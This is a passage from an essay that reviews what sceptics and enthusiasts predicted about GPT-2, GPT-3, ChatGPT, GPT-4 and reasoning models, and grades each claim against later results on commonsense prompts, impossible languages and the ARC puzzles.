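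Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published "GPT-3, Bloviator" in *MIT Technology Review* on 22 August. They argued that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and gave examples of it failing on prompts about everyday situations. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which gives the full set of tests, they wrote that OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled well. Of the 157 tests left, they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. Given this filtering, they rightly warned readers that the numbers were "essentially meaningless".

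GPT-3's answers also depended on its settings. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for the doorway. Without randomness, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. With randomness, it proposed taking the table apart, which the authors marked as a success. In another prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer without randomness and nonsense with it. Since GPT-3 got each prompt right under one setting and wrong under the other, these tests support a claim about reliability much better than a claim about what GPT-3 could not do.

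On 27 October Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared trying to build intelligent machines by enlarging language models to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes. He said such planes might break altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach. Larger language models did go on to break performance records. Whether they have led to intelligent machines depends on what LeCun would count as one, which he didn't specify. Reasoning models make his claim even harder to judge, because developers did more than enlarge language models to create them.

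The blogger nostalgebraist made a more specific claim about limits in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. He predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". He also predicted that people would make wonderful things with them. Models now solve research-level mathematics problems, so the claim about abstract reasoning was badly wrong. The best defence of it is that he meant models trained only to predict text.

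The boldest forecast on the other side came from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, because he had expected the gains from scaling to start shrinking before 100 billion parameters, and at 175 billion they had not. He therefore expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger to improve further, and thought that intelligence might be simple learning methods applied at a large enough scale.

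Branwen correctly predicted that scaling would continue and succeed, but he wrongly thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". His most checkable prediction was that WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, would be solved by the time models had 10 trillion parameters. But nobody can apply that threshold without knowing models' sizes, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's.

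### Failure examples that people ran again

Several of the sceptics published the exact prompts that the models had failed on, and others later tried the same prompts, or close variants, on newer models. These retests are the closest thing to a natural experiment in the early record, because they put much the same questions to different models.

| Prompt | First answer | Later answer | Who ran it again |
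| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cookies on plates (Marcus) | GPT-2: four plates with one cookie each make 24 | GPT-3, 2020, on variants: two right, one wrong | A user of AI Dungeon |
| "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller) | GPT-2: no correct continuation | GPT-3, 2020: all two-digit additions right | OpenAI, on its own set of sums |
| A bear and some sticks (Bender and Koller) | GPT-2: no usable advice | GPT-3, 2020: some relevant advice | Branwen |
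| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette (Marcus and Davis) | GPT-3: it kept falling on the floor | GPT-3, March 2022: it made the taste worse | Gary Smith |
| Walking downstairs backwards, eyes closed (Smith) | GPT-3, January 2022: four conflicting answers | GPT-3, March 2022: not safe, twice | Gary Smith |
| The Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt (Hofstadter and Bender) | GPT-3, 2022: October 2016 | GPT-3, 2022, told it could reject nonsense: rejected such questions | A reader on LessWrong |

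The newer answers are better in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. The cookie transcripts, for example, could support either a sceptic or an enthusiast. The AI Dungeon user reported that GPT-3 had handled all of Marcus's examples well, although in his own transcript it put eight cookies on three plates. GPT-3 then also wrote the user's next line, where it corrected itself to three. He took this as a sign that the model had more knowledge than its answers showed. Another reader asked about four plates with two cookies each and needed about 20 attempts to get "eight".

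AI Dungeon was also a poor way to test GPT-3. In at least one of its modes that summer, GPT-2 wrote the first reply, so testers may sometimes have mistaken GPT-2's output for GPT-3's.

Another problem in judging GPT-3 was that it chose its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question could vary. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith repeated questions that GPT-3 had answered badly in January, along with two from Marcus and Davis, and got much more sensible answers. He also noticed that some answers improved overnight, and concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting them by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, endorsed this charge, then reported that Smith had withdrawn it. OpenAI had hired about 40 people to write and rank example answers for training, but it denied that anyone edited the model's replies.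 A reader of the blog pointed out the randomness. He asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, several times in a row and got both good and bad answers.

Smith's new questions were more informative than his old ones, because he would have overestimated GPT-3's progress if he had asked only the old ones. The model had improved on the published examples but still failed on new ones that a child would find easy. When Smith asked whether a person could run faster while holding their feet, GPT-3 replied that there was no guarantee but it was "worth a try".

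### The octopus

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller built an argument from principle around prompts like these in "Climbing towards NLU", a paper presented at a conference in July 2020. They define meaning as the link between the form of an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that link.

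Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and text each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A writes that a bear is attacking, says there are only some sticks to hand, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and that A will discover the deception if A survives long enough.

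In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of the bear message, and it offered no useful help. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained on text alone.

This claim is unusually easy to check because it names the task and the class of systems, and gives the reason for the limit. It was already false before the conference took place. The GPT-3 paper, published in May, reports 100% accuracy on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition when the prompt contains worked examples. GPT-3 was a pure language model, so the claim covered it. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them.

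The bear example is less clear-cut. Branwen got relevant advice from GPT-3, and current chatbots give it routinely. But the internet has a lot of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller can still say that a model repeating such advice doesn't know what a bear is, though in that form their view of meaning can no longer predict which questions a text-trained model will get wrong, which is what they used it for in the appendix.

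### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 *The Economist* published an essay by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. The model answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was unaware of its own cluelessness.

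Within days a reader on the forum LessWrong tried similar questions after telling GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to any that were nonsense. The model did so and still answered sensible questions normally, so it could tell the two apart to a useful degree. Without that instruction, it answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, presumably because in ordinary text a question that begins "When was" usually gets a date. Branwen had made the general point in 2020 that a good answer proves a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad answer doesn't prove the knowledge is missing, because another prompt might have brought it out.

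This refutes Hofstadter's claim about what GPT-3 was capable of. He was still right that GPT-3 was an unreliable source of information in ordinary use, since people who need an answer often can't tell that their question rests on a mistake.

The default behaviour then improved, but unevenly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it showed the model answering a question about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015 by pointing out that he died in 1506. An older model had described the visit as if it had happened. But in a widely shared answer from early 2023, ChatGPT named a German swimmer as the record holder for crossing the English Channel "entirely on foot".

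In interviews in mid-2023, after GPT-4's release, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing. He had thought that machines comparable to people were probably centuries away, and now feared that they would soon surpass people. He remained critical of GPT-4's prose. His reversal is notable because he had spent decades arguing that programs of this general sort were shallow, and because few of the other people in this section have said so plainly that events contradicted their views. It does not prove that the new models understood anything.

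### Alexander and Marcus, June 2022

The same month, Alexander and Marcus argued about what such examples show. In his first post, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", Alexander wrote that GPT-3 had fixed most of the failures Marcus found in GPT-2, and that the next model would probably fix those Marcus had since found in GPT-3. Alexander ran Marcus's old prompts himself. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one judged the answers, according to passages collected in *GPT-3*, a page of a wiki about his blog.

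Some improvement was likely even if GPT-3 was no better than GPT-2, because Marcus had picked prompts that GPT-2 failed, and GPT-2's answers varied from one attempt to the next. If GPT-2's true success rate on such prompts was 20.6%, as on Marcus's own benchmark, running it again on the nine prompts would have produced about two correct answers by luck, with only about a 2% chance of five or more. This selection effect is therefore too small to explain Alexander's result.

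Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and that it was more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he disputed the conclusion drawn from this. Published examples might have been in the training data, and OpenAI still refused to let him test the model himself. More importantly, he thought the errors occurred because the system had no dependable model of the world. Correcting the failures people had noticed would not fix that, so it would keep failing somewhere.

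Alexander answered with a thought experiment. Suppose that, of all the reasoning problems one could put to a person, GPT-2 solves 20% and GPT-3 solves 40%. Marcus would easily find failures in both models, although GPT-3 is twice as good. The arithmetic supports him. Ten questions are almost certain to expose a failure in a model that is right 40% of the time, and 1,000 questions are almost certain to expose one in a model that is right 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.9999. Finding a new failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether the failure rate is falling. Alexander also argued that weakness in current models doesn't imply weakness in later ones. In a passage quoted on the wiki's *GPT-4* page, he remarked that lemurs were unimpressive for millions of years, until a somewhat enlarged version took over the world.

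The later evidence strongly favours Alexander on what would happen next. Models came to handle the old examples, new examples of the same kind, and eventually problems that few people can solve. A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that this type of error would persist would have failed to predict most of what followed.

Marcus was right about two narrower points. Models kept failing oddly on easy tasks long after they had become good at hard ones. In 2024, leading chatbots still miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". Size was also never the whole explanation for the progress. The 2022 versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions had no more parameters than the original, and OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Changes in how OpenAI trained the model probably fixed some of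 the mistakes that Alexander thought greater size had fixed.

None of these reruns can settle Marcus's remaining claim, which is about the cause. By the end of 2022, the argument was no longer mainly about prompts that specialists had collected, because OpenAI had released a chatbot to the public.

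## What did experts say about ChatGPT and GPT-4, and how did it hold up?

The best-known sceptical essay about this generation of models, Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT's launch. Deep learning, the method behind all the GPT models, means training large neural networks on a great deal of data. Enthusiasts have often quoted the title back at Marcus since. Unlike the title, several of the essay's claims can be judged right or wrong.

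### Marcus's wall

| Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Scaling may already be near diminishing returns, including on reasoning and common sense | Wrong on both within a year |
| "Scaling laws" are observed trends and might stop holding | True, but it predicts nothing by itself |
| Predicting words better is not comprehension | Ungradable |
| GPT-3 cannot reason about the most basic everyday phenomena | Too strong even in 2022 |
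| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Fair in 2022; too strong for GPT-4 |
| Deep learning on its own struggles with arithmetic | Right in 2022; out of date since reasoning models |
| A program built on symbols beat neural networks at the game NetHack | True, but weak evidence about later models |
| Combining neural networks with symbols is the best way forward | Depends on what counts as a combination |

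For his first and most important claim, Marcus cited results from DeepMind and others in which models larger than GPT-3 improved little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wrote "may" and "perhaps", so the claim shouldn't be counted as a confident forecast. But GPT-4 was much better at reasoning a year later. Even Arkoudas, a critic, called the improvement over the previous model "genuinely impressive" in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023).

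Marcus supported the claim about everyday reasoning with an example from his work with Ernest Davis. In their prompt, a thirsty person with a cold has poured a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." This was a real failure, but GPT-3 had passed nearly half of their deliberately hard prompts, so the fair criticism was that it was unreliable.

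Marcus's claims about trust held up better. GPT-3 and related models did make things up, and developers had no way to stop it. One of his examples was a "new effort by OpenAI" that had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense about the benefits of eating socks. He described that effort's failures accurately but missed its importance. It was the instruction training that, developed further, turned GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT.

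The claim about symbols is the hardest to settle. A symbolic program manipulates explicit codes by fixed rules, as a calculator does. Marcus counted DeepMind's Go program as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a classical search method. By that standard, a language model that runs code and checks its proofs with software is also a hybrid, and he was right. On a narrower reading, he wanted researchers to build symbolic components into the system. Developers mostly trained the network to write and use symbols instead, which is closer to what his opponents wanted.

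Marcus's explanation of the NetHack result has held up less well. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and he suspected that neural networks lost because they couldn't rely on similar examples. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that neural networks can now handle this kind of novelty.

Marcus stands by the essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. In a February 2025 article for Fortune, he cited remarks from late 2024 by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought models were hitting a ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that scaling laws were not physical laws. OpenAI announced o3 within weeks of those remarks. Marcus has also told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would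 not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine that can do any mental task a person can. The essay does make that argument, which remains unsettled, but its claim that the limits might already be in sight in 2022 failed.

The essay also quotes Sam Altman's 2021 prediction that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Marcus replied, "Maybe, but maybe not." Chatbots were doing both by 2023, though how much people should have relied on the advice is a separate question.

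### LeCun on ChatGPT

Many researchers were less impressed by ChatGPT than the public was. In January 2023, Yann LeCun of Meta said that "in terms of underlying techniques" ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative". NYU Tandon, where he is a professor, quoted the whole sentence, but headlines tended to drop the first half. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, pointed out that the story was less provocative than its headline.

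LeCun was right that the techniques behind ChatGPT were not new, though headlines left out that part of his comment. As The Decoder explained, Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, in 2017, and OpenAI had tuned models with human feedback before ChatGPT. LeCun's description of the product as "well put together" was also fair.

He went wrong when he turned from ChatGPT's technique to its importance and said it was "nothing revolutionary", although the public saw it as revolutionary. The public was right, because a free chatbot made from known parts changed how people used computers and what technology companies spent money on. Lipton had made the same mistake about GPT-2 four years earlier.

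LeCun also said that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories. He could not have known that researchers at Microsoft had been testing GPT-4 since the previous year. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after his remark, and competitors needed about a year to match it. Outsiders judge who is ahead by what companies have published, and in this case the published work was badly out of date.

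LeCun's best judgement that month was about reliability. In a post quoted by Digital Trends, he wrote that language models were fine as writing assistants but not good at answering questions, and that training on human feedback "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes". GPT-4 still made things up, though less often than ChatGPT, as its greatest admirers admitted. But people began using chatbots as search engines almost at once, so LeCun's warning about quality was a poor predictor of how people would use them.

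### Chomsky's examples

On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, *The New York Times* published the essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). Noam Chomsky is the most influential linguist of the past century. His co-authors were another linguist and a director of AI at a technology company. They argued from principle that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects", and gave examples, some of which can be tested.

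Chomsky and colleagues thought the deepest flaw of programs like ChatGPT was that they could not say what is not the case and what could not be the case. Their first example is an apple. Saying that it falls is a description, and saying that it will fall if you open your hand is a prediction. An explanation adds that it would not have fallen but for gravity. Taken literally, their claim was false when they wrote it, because ChatGPT could produce sentences about what would happen to an apple without gravity. They could reply that the model was repeating explanations it had read, but then producing such a sentence would no longer show whether a machine can explain.

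The second example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. A user put the sentence to ChatGPT within 40 minutes of the start of a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT replied that John was unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that communicating with him was difficult or impossible. This was one informal trial, and Chomsky and colleagues had hedged their prediction with "may well". It is still odd that they published the prediction when they could have tested it in a minute.

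Better evidence on syntax came later, and some of it supports the sceptics. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus, tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from early 2025. It could count the letters in "strawberry", but it failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. It also failed on "Escher sentences", such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean. Because the model is small, the result doesn't establish a limit on larger ones.

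The third example has led to a research programme. Chomsky and colleagues claimed that language models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Impossible languages have rules that no human language has, such as marking a verb as plural by putting an ending exactly four words after it. Chomsky holds that children are born with a grammar that rules such languages out. If a model learns them just as easily, it can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

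Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first direct test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in ways such as shuffling the words, reversing sentences, or moving verb markers a fixed distance. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times each, and measured perplexity on new sentences. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, which contradicted Chomsky. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2, though with only one training run per condition.

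The finding did not generalise well. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on impossible versions made by altering each one. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, and sometimes it did better on the impossible one. A review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), concludes that the impossible languages that models do find hard are simply more complex or random.

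Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, then tried larger models. Their measure was how much higher a model's perplexity was on an altered language than on its ordinary counterpart:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb marker moved four words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
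| Words shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

The gap nearly vanishes in the largest model for the two alterations that follow a rule. Random shuffling stays hard because there is no rule to learn. But Llama and Qwen had already learned normal English before this training, so their size may not be the only reason they did better.

"Equal facility" is therefore false as a claim about every impossible language, but close to true of large models on several rule-based ones. Chomsky correctly predicted the trend in an email quoted by Marcus in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, writing that as models improved at real languages, they would improve at impossible ones too. But he presented this as a reason why no improvement could ever count in the models' favour, so it can't be used to judge what the models can do, since a system can be useless as a theory of how children learn to speak and still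 be very good at using language.

The human half of the comparison also has a problem. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares co-authors with the 2024 study, points out that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Chomsky, however, allows that people may learn such languages as puzzles.

The last example is a conversation about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and declined to give a view, which the authors called "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". But they also wrote that its programmers had restricted what it could say about controversial subjects. If so, the evasive answer reflects OpenAI's training and is poor evidence of what a language model could say. The authors' safer prediction, that developers would keep struggling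 to allow useful answers while preventing objectionable ones, has held up.

Marcus defended the essay's overall message but conceded that it was overwritten and that its examples were anecdotal. He noted that single examples proved little because ChatGPT's answers varied so much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, was harsher. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, he compared Chomsky to people who had dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993 (quoted in Downes, 2023). The comparison has held up on usefulness. The essay had allowed that such programs might be useful in "some narrow domains", such as computer programming and finding rhymes.

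### "Sparks" of general intelligence

Two weeks later, researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, made the boldest claim on the other side. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", their 155-page paper about an early version of GPT-4, called the model's performance "strikingly close to human-level", as Fox Business reported, and argued that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete AGI.

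Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, explained the method in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). He didn't trust the usual benchmarks because nobody at Microsoft knew exactly what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model could reproduce a secret code that Google had placed in one large set of tests to reveal whether a model had seen them. So his team invented tasks they thought were unlikely to be online. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language meant for mathematical diagrams, and got a crude but recognisable one. According to a *New York Times* report carried by the Khaleej Times, they then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on top.

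This is a sensible way to discover what a model can do, partly because inventing new tasks reduces the risk that the model has memorised the answers. But it is a bad way to measure how often the model succeeds, because the researchers chose which tasks to try and judged many of the answers themselves, without a systematic comparison with people or other models. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of using research papers as "PR pitches" and noted that the researchers themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. His question is a good one, because nobody had defined what would make the AGI claim false.

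Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests either. Microsoft had used a version from before OpenAI's safety training, and said that the public one was less powerful. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data. Marcus argued that this made it impossible to explain the model's successes or predict its failures. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor warned that GPT-4's training data might have included questions from the exams used to test it. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems published on the programming site Codeforces before its training cutoff, but none of ten easy problems published later.

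In a paper from August 2023, Arkoudas gave GPT-4 a set of 21 reasoning problems and analysed its mistakes in detail. He concluded that despite occasional flashes of brilliance it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". Like Bubeck, he relied on a small set of problems that he had chosen himself. Bubeck looked mainly at the best answers and Arkoudas at the worst, and both described real behaviour, which shows how little this informal method settles. Bubeck's observation that GPT-4 could solve olympiad problems and still get primary-school addition wrong fits the evidence better than either paper's main conclusion.

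Some of Bubeck's claims were plainly wrong. He said that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding", largely because it did well on mock job interviews, although he warned that such interviews were designed for people. In October 2023 researchers introduced SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems, and the best model they tested solved about 2% of them. Bubeck also expected that developers could soon completely stop models from inventing details when summarising a text they had been given, but developers only reduced the problem.

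Bubeck was much more accurate about GPT-4's weaknesses. His favourite example was a planning puzzle that starts with 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks for one digit on the left to be changed so that the total becomes 591. Raising the 7 by one adds 3, so the 7 should become an 8, but you have to notice this before you answer. GPT-4 would pick a digit more or less at random, get the sum wrong, and then make further errors that supported the first. Bubeck suspected that next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that a model would need to generate answers differently to plan and correct itself.

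| Weakness Bubeck named | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No new mathematical theorems | Gone |
| Poor planning | Gone for short puzzles; still a problem in long, loosely defined work |
| Errors in arithmetic | Mostly gone, through written working and the use of code |
| Made-up facts | Less common, not gone |
| No memory between conversations | Developers work around it by storing notes for the model |
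| Hard to teach new concepts | Easier within a conversation; using a model still doesn't normally change its parameters |

Reasoning models brought most of the improvement in planning. They can try one digit and, if it fails, try another before they answer, which is roughly the change Bubeck had asked for. The remaining weakness appears in paid work, such as the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index.

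Bubeck said that proving theorems people could not prove would be a clean demonstration of new mathematics, and he thought this plausible but not certain. He then wondered what people would make of it if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and nobody could understand the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians had checked them with several programs by the next day. Bubeck named the wrong company's model, but it is hard to think of a speculative remark from 2023 that has come closer.

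### LeCun's table

LeCun made a more precise claim about the limits of language models in January 2022, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

Within a year, it was clear that this was false. ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind correctly, and its underlying model had learned from text alone. GPT-4 is weaker evidence because its training also included images. Later training data may have included transcripts of the interview, but models also answered correctly when the question used other objects and surfaces. The egg puzzle requires more physical understanding than the table question, and the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested worked only with text.

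People often write about trays, trolleys and spilled drinks, and a model can learn the general pattern from them even if LeCun was right that hardly anyone writes down such an obvious fact. He could still argue that a robot needs to learn from video or touch, but that is a different claim, and a chatbot's answers don't test it.

In March 2023, during a debate at New York University, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time, each based on the ones before. His reason was that small errors compound as the text gets longer. The deadline is March 2028, but the prediction looks very unlikely to come true, because with about 15 months left the leading chatbots and coding agents are still built on models of this type. A fair test would be how the most widely used models generate text in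 March 2028, regardless of how they were trained.

### Gates and Hinton change their minds

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, isn't an AI researcher and had money at stake, but he set a test in advance, which few experts do. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, without specific training on the questions. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the work to take two or three years. OpenAI returned within a few months with GPT-4, which got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. An outside examiner gave it the top grade overall.

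Gates wrote in March 2023 that he had just seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. In *On overexcitable children*, Aaronson contrasted this passage with the sneers of people who thought such admirers had been duped. It is reasonable to worry that the model may have seen the biology exam's questions in training even if it was "not specifically trained" on them, since the internet is full of biology practice questions. But Gates was also impressed by its answer to a question outside the exam, about what to say to the father of a sick child. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet against AI on his own exams, was surprised in the same month.

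In the email argument over Chomsky's essay, Geoffrey Hinton argued that ChatGPT understood some things. A former student had asked it how many legs there are on the rear left side of a cat, and it had said four. Hinton put the same question to a young man with a learning disability, who also said four, and asked whether anyone would conclude that the man understood nothing. Marcus replied that a broken clock is right twice a day without understanding time.

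In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He changed his mind partly because of GPT-4's performance and partly because of how language models compare with the brain. They store far more facts than any person does in far fewer connections, which suggested to him that their learning method might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each has learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly in words. For decades he had assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better, and he now doubted it.

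He changed his mind more openly than most people in the field have, and he had earlier erred in the other direction about radiologists. His new view also rests on an argument from principle, this time in the models' favour. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", which puts the earliest date in 2028.

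## What did experts say about reasoning models and GPT-5, and how did it hold up?

In November 2024, GPT-4 was twenty months old and had no clear successor. The Information, a technology site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Experts began arguing about whether scaling had stalled, although OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier.

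### The plateau reports

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In December he told a conference that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman publicly responded to the reports by saying "there is no wall".

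The reports were right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it solved 37% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam, well above GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, solved 87%. Altman was also right, because he was talking about whether models would keep improving, while Sutskever was talking about one way of improving them.

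Gary Marcus treated the slowdown as a vindication. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accepted that giving models more time to reason was "the next big thing", but doubted that it would be enough. He noticed that every company was demonstrating its reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so generate unlimited training data, and he expected the method to work less well on open-ended problems. This was a good observation. Ten months later ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind a well-known set of puzzles, also concluded that AI could reliably automate tasks only where the model had enough background knowledge and something could verify its answers. But Marcus was wrong to describe recent progress as "mild improvements", since OpenAI had announced o3 two months before he wrote.

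His article also quotes a 2024 prediction by Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. That didn't happen, at least if "smarter" includes being able to do a skilled person's ordinary work.

The mathematician Terence Tao's early judgement of o1 has held up better than any of these. He compared working with it to advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement, and tools such as proof-checking software, might bring it to the level of a competent one. By late 2026 models had gone well past that level in mathematics, so he was right that they would improve and, if anything, too cautious.

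### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a machine could cope with something unfamiliar. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%, while average people scored about 85% by Chollet's account.

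In June 2024 Chollet helped launch a $1 million prize for solving ARC. That month, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he described a language model to Patel as a large store of small programs. In his view, it can fetch a stored program for a familiar problem but can't put together a new one for an unfamiliar problem. A bigger model stores more programs, which he said makes it more skilled but not more intelligent. When Patel asked whether the biggest model might score 80% on ARC within a year, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical", though he didn't rule it out.

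OpenAI's o3 did it in six months. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The first run cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560, compared with roughly $5 for a person. The o3 costs were estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price, and ARC Prize has since revised them. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, Willison quoted $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 published puzzles, or about $17 each.

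Whether Chollet's forecast failed depends on how it is judged. He had set no spending limit, so o3's score of 87.5% should count against him if o3 is a language model. Under ARC Prize's limit of $10,000, o3 scored 75.7%, and by that standard he was right. The version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 was different and scored only about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI had trained the December version on three quarters of the published training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but Chollet had said in June that he wanted to see a model succeed without training material that anticipated the test.

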